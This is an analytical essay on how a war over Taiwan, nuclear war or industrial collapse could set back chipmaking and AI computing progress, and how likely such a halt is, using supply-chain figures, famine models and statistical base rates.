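| Report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | TSMC's output | Other companies catch up with TSMC | 20 months |
| BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association | All Taiwanese foundries, permanently | New fabs elsewhere match their capacity | at least 3 years |
| Breckenfeld, in ChinaTalk | Fabs and engineers | New fabs work as well as TSMC's | at least 10 years |
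| Introduction to the same interview | Taiwan's whole chip industry | World output rises above the level of the early 2000s | about 15 years |

Much of the gap comes from measuring different recoveries. Samsung and Intel might match TSMC's process within two years and still be many years away from replacing its volume. Much of the rest comes from different assumptions about what happens to the engineers. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association put the cost of replacement at $350 billion, treating it as a matter of investment and construction, while Breckenfeld's worst case assumes the loss of the people who know how to run the plants.

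The 15-year estimate can also be right only if fabs outside Taiwan fail. World chip output has roughly tripled since the early 2000s, so returning to that level means losing about two-thirds of current output. By Bloomberg Economics' figures, losing Taiwan alone would remove 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips but only 31 percent of the less advanced ones, which are far more numerous. Output could fall by two-thirds if fabs elsewhere stopped for lack of Taiwanese materials and parts. But chipmakers replaced their neon and helium quickly, so it is hard to believe that nobody would find substitutes for 15 years. The estimate is more useful as a warning about lost skills than as a forecast.

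The supply of EUV machines gives a separate check on the lower figures. ASML sold 44 in 2024, bringing its total to roughly 270. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns half of the world's stock. If a war destroyed that half, about 135 machines, ASML would need about three years to replace them at its 2024 rate, even if it delivered none to anyone else. ASML could expand production, but it depends on lenses and lasers that only its current suppliers can make. Twenty months therefore looks too short to replace Taiwan's volume. Three to five years seems reasonable if many of the engineers survive and can work abroad, and a decade is possible if not.

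In all these cases, progress in computing would be set back but not stopped. TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung and Intel could still make processors within a generation or two of TSMC's best, so the best chips available would be only a little worse, but there would be very few of them.

### The effect on AI computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If this growth would otherwise have continued but a war stopped it for 20 months, sales would miss 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2, doublings. Without the war, sales at the end of that period would have been 2^(20/9), or about 4.7, times as high. If growth then resumed at its old rate, sales would reach every later level 20 months late.

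That example is milder than it looks, because fabs keep selling as many chips as they did before the war. Losing Taiwan would cut sales, perhaps by 90 percent. Developers would still have their existing machines, so their total computing power would fall less far behind than sales would. When sales double every nine months, all the chips ever sold equal about 13 months of sales at the current rate (9 ÷ ln 2). If that growth continued for another 20 months, the stock would reach 61 months' worth at that same rate. If sales froze at the pre-war level instead, the stock would reach 33 months' worth, a little over half as much. If sales fell 90 percent below that level, it would reach only 15, about a quarter as much. These figures ignore chips that wear out and any that the war destroys.

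AI developers might get more than their usual share of the remaining chipmaking capacity. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that an invasion would delay AI by years, partly because other fabs would already be fully booked and AI companies would have to outbid Apple and other buyers. In 2026 AI companies can afford to do so, and phone makers would probably lose capacity first. The paper's other reason for a delay is harder to overcome, because redesigning a chip for a new process and getting the process to work well both take time.

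Which side would lose more is unclear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West depends on Taiwan for its best chips while China is building its own supply. The essay on war timelines is less definite, since China also gets much of its computing power from chips made in Taiwan. In a war, the United States would stop selling China chips and do more to prevent smuggling. It would also still have the Arizona fabs and a larger stock of machines.

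### Could a war speed AI up?

War sped up the development of computing in the 1940s, and Cold War budgets paid for IBM's early computers and the first integrated circuits. A government at war with China might do the same for AI. It could spend far more than investors would, put every leading researcher on one project and take chips away from advertising and entertainment. A small group of traders on the play-money forecasting site Manifold put the chance that this boost would outweigh the disruption to chip supplies at 18 percent (*Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*).

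If three companies had equal amounts of computing power and the government put their existing chips under one management, the largest possible training run would triple. At a doubling every nine months, that equals about 14 months of growth, which would make up for much of a 20-month pause. The government could do this only once, however, and the merged project would have fewer chips left for the experiments on which software progress seems to depend, and none for the companies' customers.

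More money would help much less, because AI companies were already buying every leading-edge chip they could get before any war. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that data centres are held back by a shortage of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that construction takes twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. Emergency powers could shorten the wait for permits, and crews could work through the night, but it would take longer to train experienced engineers and build EUV machines.

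The wartime precedents are also a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, because ENIAC's builders could buy their tubes from factories that no enemy could reach. A war that spared the fabs, such as a short clash that frightened both governments into crash programmes, might well speed AI up. If the fabs were destroyed, AI would probably slow for several years, although software could reduce the slowdown.

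### Whether chips deter an attack, and how likely one is

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". China needs Taiwanese chips too, and Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut China's output by 11 percent in the first year. Wright and Vest think such losses restrain China mainly in small conflicts. China's exports equal about 20 percent of its GDP and its consumers cannot replace foreign demand, so after a limited show of force it would want to resume normal trade quickly. A government that had decided on a full-scale invasion would already have accepted years of lost growth. Yadav and Reason also doubt that threatening to destroy the fabs would stop an invasion, because China's leaders care about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips.

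American policy may be weakening whatever protection the fabs give Taiwan. Export controls stop China from buying the best AI chips made there, which leaves it with less to lose if production ends. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that Chinese leaders who believed the United States was close to a breakthrough in AI might look for ways to slow it. Stratechery points out that missiles could destroy the fabs without an invasion. Moving production to Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable, but could give it less reason to defend the island.

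In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics judged the probability of an invasion to be low but rising. It rated a total blockade unlikely, because it might force China to choose between backing down and going to war. The most likely of its five scenarios was a further increase in tension, which would cost the world economy 0.2 percent in the first year. American intelligence agencies expect China's armed forces to be capable of an invasion by 2027, but this does not mean they expect its leaders to order one.

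Forecasters on Manifold were more worried. Around the start of 2026 they gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, according to the essay on war timelines. Both figures imply roughly 10 to 12 percent a year. The essay's author thought the 22 percent figure was a bit high and had bet against it, and nearly a year of that period has since passed without an invasion. An earlier forecast on Metaculus gave a lower chance, 25 percent, of a full-scale invasion within ten years, but a 50 percent chance of a blockade. If that is roughly right, the fabs are more likely to be cut off by a blockade than bombed.

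## Nuclear war, industrial collapse and the rebuilding of chipmaking

After a war over Taiwan, companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea could still build new fabs. A disaster could halt computing worldwide only if it also crippled most of those places and prevented their recovery until the engineers had died and their machines had worn out. Some technologies have disappeared for centuries, though usually from one region at a time.

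### Technologies lost in antiquity

Around 1200 BC, fires destroyed most of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, and within a few generations the Greeks could no longer write. Their script, Linear B, had about 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods such as oil, sheep and chariots. Palace scribes used it almost entirely for accounts on clay tablets, and perhaps only a few dozen people at each palace knew it. Once the palaces stopped collecting goods, nobody needed the accounts or trained new scribes. Greece went without writing for some 400 years, until Greeks borrowed the alphabet of Phoenicia, in what is now Lebanon.

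The loss of writing set back Greece but not the state of the art, because Egypt and Phoenicia had kept writing all along. The alphabet the Greeks later borrowed was also much easier to learn than the script they had lost.

The closest ancient parallel to a loss of computing is the loss of the skill behind the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculating machine that divers recovered from a Greek shipwreck in 1901. Craftsmen built it in the second or first century BC. When its user turned a knob, at least 30 gears moved pointers that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and the dates of likely eclipses. Archaeologists have found nothing as complex from the next thousand years. Simpler geared calendars from the Byzantine and Islamic worlds suggest that part of the skill survived, but machines of similar complexity reappeared only with the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe.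 No single disaster explains the gap. Perhaps only a few workshops made such machines, for rich customers, in which case the skill could have died out without a war.

Luisa Rodriguez, who in 2019 and 2020 studied recovery from civilisational collapse, gives two more examples of lost know-how. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824. The Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time, but a finished building can be a poor substitute for someone who knows how to make one. People on the Torres Islands of Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations.

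Printed books make a complete loss of knowledge much less likely today. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. Some 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Digital records hold far more, but people need working computers to read them, and hard disks often fail within a decade or so. Companies keep the layouts of modern chips and the exact settings of chipmaking machines mostly as secret files. Libraries would therefore preserve the principles of chipmaking much better than the details.

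People are also far more specialised than they were in the Bronze Age. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that ordinary people often came through past collapses fairly well, because they could go on farming or foraging without rulers to tax them. Few people in rich countries could do that now. They depend on distant suppliers for food, power and medicine, so Kemp expects a global collapse to be much worse than earlier, regional ones.

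### Deaths and famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising air may carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within weeks. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher, and it can stay up for years. In what scientists call nuclear winter, less light reaches the ground, temperatures fall and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

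Climate, crop and fishery models give the following estimates for two wars between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies.

| Soot, million tonnes | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year | Fall in calories from main crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 7% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | up to 50% |
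| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | about 90% |

The models use the world of 2010, with 6.7 billion people. They assume that stored food has run out, that countries have stopped trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. If people ate all of that grain, wasted no food and shared it equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

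Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, are even more hopeful. They modelled the case with 150 million tonnes and concluded that continued trade and foods that need little sunlight, such as protein grown from microbes in factories, could feed the whole world. But governments might stop exporting food out of fear. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, found that many countries would lose between half and all of their food imports.

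Critics mostly dispute the amount of soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, found the amount hard to predict because scientists know little about how modern cities would burn. Its example of a large war involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the worst case above. The review committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. Boyd and Wilson, who study which islands might survive such catastrophes, cite an estimate of 30 million tonnes of soot for an American–Russian war, with a range of 14 to 66 million. In the famine models, 27 million tonnes would leave about 1.4 billion people without food.

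Some researchers doubt that a nuclear war would cause much cooling. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that only 20 percent of large nuclear wars would cool the land by 1°C or more, and 1 percent by 4°C or more. Mike Hinge, one of Rivers's co-authors, objected in a comment that the post assumes firestorms are unlikely, which is the point in dispute. Scientists at Rutgers University expect firestorms to loft large amounts of soot, while those at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect almost none.

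*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that this split between universities and weapons laboratories goes back to the 1980s. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement, though he considers neither side politically neutral. Knowing the scientists' motives does not settle whether a modern city would burn in a firestorm. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

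### How large a war would stop chipmaking

Nuclear winter matters less for chipmaking than for food supplies if the war directly hits the countries that supply the fabs. The 4,400-warhead scenario assumes attacks on the United States, Japan and Germany, as well as Russia, China, France and Britain. American and Japanese companies make much of the equipment in a fab, and German companies make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's lithography machines. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not attacked in this scenario, but their companies would soon run short of parts and materials.

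Production can also fall by a much larger share than the capacity destroyed. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) cites wartime Japan, where production fell by about 80 percent while about 30 percent of industrial capacity was destroyed. Japan was also under blockade, so bombing does not explain the whole drop. A fab could face both damage and missing imports after a nuclear war.

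A war between India and Pakistan would affect the leading chipmakers mainly through food. In an early version of the famine models, which Boyd and Wilson reproduce, 5 million tonnes of soot reduces the calories produced in the United States by 10.5 percent and in China by 13.2 percent. Rich countries could probably keep their fabs open after losses of that size. With 27 million tonnes, production falls by about 59 percent in both countries. The United States might still feed its people by using grain that now goes to animals. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan import more than half of their calories, and would struggle to keep their fabs running if exporters stopped selling. A regional nuclear war could therefore stop much of the world's chipmaking even if no bombs fell on a chipmaking country, but only if the soot estimates are right and food trade breaks down.

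Industry could also collapse without a nuclear war, for example after a huge solar storm that disabled electricity grids. Estimates in *No Place to Hide?* range from a manageable disruption to the loss of 10 to 15 percent of the world economy. Even the highest estimate is not far above Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a war over Taiwan. The fabs and their staff would survive, so progress would probably pause until engineers restored the grid and the supply chain.

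### Which states might keep working

Boyd and Wilson found that only five island countries could still feed their people after a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia would have enough food left over for another 85 million people, according to preliminary figures that were revised slightly before publication. *No Place to Hide?* also ranks Australia as the most resilient country, and lists Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand as the next best places to survive a loss of sunlight. No country in the Southern Hemisphere makes leading-edge chips.

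New Zealand could have enough food after a nuclear war and still struggle without imports. Its crop yields might fall by 8 to 61 percent, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, but it exports several times as much food as its people eat. However, it has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel, which farmers need for tractors and hauliers for lorries. It also imports valves, lubricants, tyres and computer chips, and it often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery.

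Boyd and Wilson warn that these shortages could worsen one another until people in the country lived much as farmers did in the eighteenth century. In a University of Otago statement, they said they knew of no national plan for such a disaster. Australia is better placed because it produces about three times as much energy as it uses. But most of the energy it produces is coal and gas, and it imports most of its petrol and diesel.

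Trade between surviving countries might be the best hope for computing. Singapore has no nuclear weapons, has several large fabs for older kinds of chip, and lies near the equator, where cooling would do less harm to crops. But it imports more than 90 percent of its food. Australia would have grain to sell and would need chips, so both countries would gain a great deal from keeping a shipping route open.

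### What a fab needs

Electricity is the easiest requirement to meet. TSMC's consumption in 2024 averaged about 2.9 gigawatts across its many fabs, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* gives 55 to 65 megawatts for one older fab, which a medium-sized hydroelectric dam could provide. The supply has to be very steady, because a brief dip in voltage can ruin the wafers being processed.

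Pure materials are harder to obtain. Silicon comes from ordinary quartz, but chipmakers need it with only about one foreign atom in a hundred billion. Refiners turn crude silicon into a gas, distil the gas repeatedly and convert it back into a solid. Wafer makers melt the solid, slowly pull a single large crystal from the melt and saw the crystal into discs. A fab also uses hundreds of chemicals and enormous amounts of purified water, and a large one may have more than 40 miles of water pipes.

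The machines that print patterns on chips are even harder to make. Each of ASML's EUV machines has over 100,000 parts and costs around $200 million, compared with about $40 million for a lithography machine in 2009. Survivors who had to start again would use older methods, such as the one chipmakers used in the 1960s, when they pressed a patterned glass plate against the wafer and shone a lamp through it.

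| What a leading-edge chipmaker needs | Main suppliers in the world |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 |
| High-purity quartz for the pots in which silicon melts | 2 |
| Older lithography machines | 3 |
| Chip-design software | 3 |
| Stacked memory for AI chips | 3 |
| Silicon wafers | 5 |

A fab with all the right machines still needs people who know how to run them. A leading-edge chip goes through about 1,000 processing steps. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, 37 percent of the chips would work (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37), but at 99 percent, only about one in 23,000 would. Engineers raise the success rate through years of trial and error with their own machines, and much of what they learn never appears in textbooks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* adds that a war may kill these engineers, draft them or interrupt the education of their successors.

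A fab also needs enough customers to repay its cost. Gwern puts the cost of a new fab, before adjusting for inflation, at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $5 billion in 2010, and an estimated $20 billion for one that TSMC was planning in 2017. After adjusting for inflation, the TSMC fab would cost nearly as much as the whole Manhattan Project. The expense has driven most companies out of advanced chipmaking. About 20 could make chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make the 22- and 20-nanometre chips of the early 2010s, and three are now at or near the frontier.

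A $20 billion fab that processed 25,000 wafers a month, with 500 working phone processors on each wafer, would make 150 million processors a year. If Australia and New Zealand somehow built one, that would be more than four processors a year for each of their roughly 33 million people. If customers bought them all, spreading the cost of the fab over five years would add about $27 to the price of each processor. If they bought only 10 million a year, it would add $400. A small society would do better to build a much simpler fab and accept much worse chips. Gwern argues that knowledge of advanced chipmaking would be "sterile" without large fabs, because engineers would have to make every chip by hand in small batches, and each improvement would make a batch more expensive.

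A very small group can make simple chips. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment. The chips' features were about the size of those on the first microprocessor. But he could buy pure wafers and chemicals, which survivors of a collapse would first have to learn to make.

### How long surviving chips would last

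Survivors could use existing chips for a while. In 2021 alone, the industry made more than 140 chips for every person alive. If a war killed four-fifths of humanity but left the chips intact, there would be about 700 from that year for each survivor. Most of these are simple parts for controlling power, sensors or household appliances, but survivors could also salvage chips from billions of phones and computers.

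Chips age even though they have no moving parts. Electric current gradually shifts the metal atoms in their wiring, electric fields degrade their transistors, and repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder that connects them to the circuit board. Heat speeds up most of this, so the most heavily used chips tend to fail first. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded about 220 faults in the chips and their memory in 54 days, equivalent to 9 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, if every fault were permanent, half the chips would be gone in about seven years and 85 percent in 20. Many such faults disappear when the operator restarts the machine, so the true rate of loss is probably lower.

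Ordinary computers can last for decades. Many home computers from the early 1980s still work, and the computers on the Voyager space probes were still working in the mid-2020s, almost 50 years after launch, despite a failed memory chip. If 2 percent of working chips fail each year, two-thirds will still work after 20 years and more than a third after 50. Disks, fans, batteries and power supplies would usually fail before the processor, and owners could repair one machine with parts from another. Spare computers kept cool and dry would age very slowly.

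No one has tried to keep a modern society's computers running without new parts, so any estimate is rough. Most AI chips in constant use would probably fail within 10 to 20 years. Carefully maintained office computers might last 20 to 40 years, and simple control chips longer. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could shorten all these times, because its electromagnetic pulse can damage power grids and electronics anywhere in line of sight of the blast.

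Chipmakers would also need the old chips, because computers control nearly every machine in a modern fab. Engineers would have to restart production before their own equipment failed, or go back to machines that people can operate by hand.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

Rodriguez considered a collapse so deep that the survivors' descendants went back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return within years if the climate allowed it, because people in several parts of the world had invented it independently soon after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict, since the industrial revolution happened only once. She guessed that farmers starting from nothing would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise. Her pessimistic estimate, which assumes Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, was an average of 90,000 years.

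She then estimated how much the remains of the old civilisation would speed this up.

| What differs from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Less easy fuel and ore, but much to salvage | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, through hygiene and simple medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
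| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these together gives a speed-up of roughly 3 to 90 times. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, a factor she calls very speculative. Without it, her best guess would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

Kemp's history gives some reason to doubt that line. In his account, large states often fall because inequality and corruption have already weakened them, so their institutions may be in poor shape when disaster comes. *No Place to Hide?*, which he co-wrote, finds that trust, low inequality and good government help societies withstand disasters. A refuge with those qualities might keep much of what Rodriguez hopes for, but she was writing about the whole world.

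Rodriguez warned that parts of her draft were probably wrong. By the time she published it, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming difficult for a very long time. One reader thought she was too pessimistic about the timescale and expected survivors to be "well into the 20th century" within ten years. The two estimates differ so much partly because the reader assumed a different collapse, in which billions of people survive, including many who remember how things worked. Rodriguez agrees that recovery would be much harder once everyone who had run the old systems was dead.

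Small populations also tend to lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares teaching to photocopying, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils do better than the teacher, and others can learn from them. A small population may have no such pupils, so the skill gets worse with each generation. This would be a particular danger for chipmaking, where small errors over many steps add up to a chip that doesn't work.

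A lack of fuel seems a weaker reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild. Industrial societies have burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach, but Rodriguez points out that a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Australia has large surface mines too. Survivors could also burn charcoal and build water wheels and simple generators. She is less confident that enough fuel and ore would remain after several collapses in a row.

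*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a collapse can last for generations or centuries and still be recoverable. A recovery after 500 years would be good news for humanity's future, but computing would still have stopped progressing for the rest of this century.

### The 24 years from transistor to microprocessor

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs demonstrated the first transistor in December 1947, and Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in November 1971. The 24 years between these events are a rough guide to how long an industrial society might need to make simple computer chips again after losing the ability to make any.

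Rebuilding chipmaking could be faster than developing it the first time because the builders would know what to aim for. The first transistors were made of germanium, and the industry spent years moving to silicon. In the early 1960s, the electrical behavior of a promising type of transistor kept drifting until researchers found that tiny traces of sodium were to blame. Rebuilders could look up that answer in a textbook. They would also have working chips to examine, and Soviet engineers copied IBM's mainframes seven to eight years after the originals.

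The inventors of the transistor had big advantages, however. In 1947 the United States had about 144 million people, undamaged factories and a chemical industry that had learned to purify germanium and silicon for wartime radar. Its armed forces were also willing to pay for expensive early chips. If progress is proportional to resources, as in Kurzweil's equations, Australia and New Zealand, with less than a quarter of the population, would need about 105 years to make the same progress at the same level of effort per person. Copying might shorten this a great deal, but most of the old computers would have failed by then.

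Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. That increase took a growing worldwide industry half a century. Getting from the first transistor in 1947 to the frontier of 2026 took 79 years. Even if rebuilders could do it twice as fast, the lasting delay would be about 40 years, plus any time they needed to restore an economy like that of 1947.

The delay would be much shorter if a few older fabs kept running. The best chips made in Singapore are comparable to the most advanced chips of the early 2010s, so engineers there would begin about 15 years behind the old peak instead of 79. They would still have to replace their Dutch, Japanese and American machines as they wore out.

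## How likely a halt is

Progress in computing continued through two world wars and the Great Depression. Laplace's rule of succession turns this record into a probability. If something has happened in S out of N trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2). None of the three crises stopped progress, so the rule puts the chance of the next one doing so at (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or one in five.

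The rule assumes that every crisis has the same unknown chance of stopping progress, and that before the first crisis every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The first assumption fits computing badly. None of the three crises was a worldwide collapse or destroyed the leading country's industry, and progress continuing through the Depression is little evidence that it would continue through a nuclear war.

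### Counting the trials

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Nordhaus found almost no downward trend in the cost of computing before 1945, so arguably only the Second World War tested the trend. Someone else might add the Cold War, or count each year since the American census of 1890 as a separate trial.

| What counts as a trial | Trials without a halt | Chance of a halt in the next trial |
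|---|---|---|
| The Second World War only | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| Two world wars and the Depression | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| The same three and the Cold War | 4 | 1 in 6 |
| Each year since 1890 | 136 | 1 in 138 |

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule's answer depends on the unit of time. Its example is two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two in three chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11 in 21. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not depend on the unit. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is 1/(1 + t/T). Computing has gone 136 years without a halt, so the formula gives a 3.5 percent chance of one in the next five years, 13 percent in the next 20 and 36 percent in the next 75.

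Those figures are probably too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, works as if the event had already happened once. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an online essay, points out that Laplace's rule would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, at 50 percent, which was clearly too high even then. For events that have never happened, the essay suggests using 1/(N + M + 2) and choosing M so that the chance in the first trial looks reasonable.

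Three crises are so few that the estimate depends almost entirely on M. A person who in 1914 gave a crisis a one in ten chance of stopping progress (M = 8) would now say one in 13, while a person who began at one in 50 would now say one in 53. Yearly data on nuclear war reduce this dependence somewhat. After 77 years without one, Laplace's rule gives a 1.3 percent chance for the next year, and the corrected rule gives 0.8 percent with the essay's example of M = 50.

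### The anthropic shadow

A clean record might also mislead because the worst outcomes leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this makes us underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares. If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater, so the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these impacts are rare.

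In their example, a giant eruption occurs with probability P in a given million years, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that an eruption took place is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this comes to one in 11. The true risk is 5.5 times the estimate from the record. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the past for events that would certainly wipe us out.

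Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they left out half the evidence. Humanity's long survival is a reason to think that deadly eruptions are rare. Suppose geologists find signs of one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance per period is one half or one in 11. If 90 percent of eruptions are fatal, as before, the probabilities are as follows.

| What the record contains | If the chance of an eruption is 1/2 | If it is 1/11 |
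|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. If the true chance were one half, survivors would expect to see one eruption in 11 periods, but there would almost certainly be no survivors. Taking both facts into account, the record favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1, exactly as it would if eruptions were harmless. In Thomas's terms, the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

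Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply with an analogy to a fishing net. If the holes in the net are six inches wide, catching only large fish tells the fisher nothing about small ones. Thomas agrees, but points out that the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond, whereas our survival depends heavily on how often volcanoes erupt. He also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's geology. Her existence never depended on our volcanoes, so her data isn't subject to the shadow. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same data and differs only in knowing that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's opinion of volcanoes.

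He expects some philosophers to disagree about what a person should believe before knowing who or where they are, when the number of people who exist depends on the outcome. His side of the argument seems better. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, had already rejected the correction two years earlier.

The dispute has limited bearing on computing. If the Second World War had wrecked the electronics industry for a century, historians would still be here to write about it. Survivorship bias would lead us to underestimate only the risk of a halt that would kill nearly everyone.

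*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* nevertheless applies the idea to the future of AI. It predicts that before the early 2030s a disaster short of extinction will set AI back by years or decades. The disaster could be a bioterrorist attack that turns the world against AI, or a war between the United States and China that breaks the chip supply chain. Either could happen, but the shadow is no reason to expect it. Even those who accept the shadow use it to correct inferences from a past we know we survived, and we don't yet know who will survive the 2030s.

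### What the sizes of past wars show

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that new wars seemed to begin at random at a steady average rate, and that their sizes seemed to follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war killing x people is proportional to x⁻ᵅ. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new one began every 1.91 years on average.

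Both regularities held up. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset estimated α at 1.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times rarer. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. If nothing about war has changed, the chance of another war that large is 43 percent per century. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, the same approach gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a very wide range. At a constant rate, that is about 0.05 percent a year. Such a war would kill about 60 times as many people in battle as the Second World War, the deadliest in the data, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the record.

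Chance alone could explain the "long peace" since 1945, which many people take as a sign that something changed. Clauset counted the wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter of the total, and found ten between 1914 and 1939 but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, by giving each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. A stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars appeared in 62 percent of these histories. The postwar pattern would have to last about another century after 2003 to become statistically convincing.

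The absence of war between great powers since 1945 is still only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counts about two such wars per century over the last five centuries, or a risk of about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one is 19 percent. If the yearly risk had fallen to 0.5 percent in 1945, the chance would be 67 percent. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now put a 77 percent probability on the lower one. Weighting both rates by their probabilities still gives a 15 percent chance of a great-power war in the next 20 years.

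Statisticians also disagree about whether the data contain a break. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) analyses the same 95 wars and finds a point after which battle deaths follow a different pattern. To date this change more precisely, the paper adds counts of certain words in books, an idea from the psychologist Steven Pinker. This method assumes that word use and the pattern of battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption. The two results are compatible, because Clauset argues only that a dramatic change is unlikely, and his test can miss a moderate one.

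Pinker, the best-known defender of the view that war has declined, also rejects the way Braumoeller counts conflicts. In National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike*, he objects to treating every use of force as equally likely to grow into a larger war. The danger of a larger war was much smaller when the United States fired cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998 than when it invaded Iraq in 2003. His objection is reasonable, and nuclear weapons strengthen it, because governments that have them take care not to let small clashes grow.

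Braumoeller worries most about how large a war can get once it has started. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, with 50 wars per century, the chance of a war in the next 100 years whose battle deaths exceed 1 percent of the world's population is 13 percent. Battle deaths in the Second World War reached about 0.7 percent. He also gives any war that passes 1,000 battle deaths a 1 percent chance of becoming more intense than every international war of the last two centuries. Over 50 independent wars, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent.

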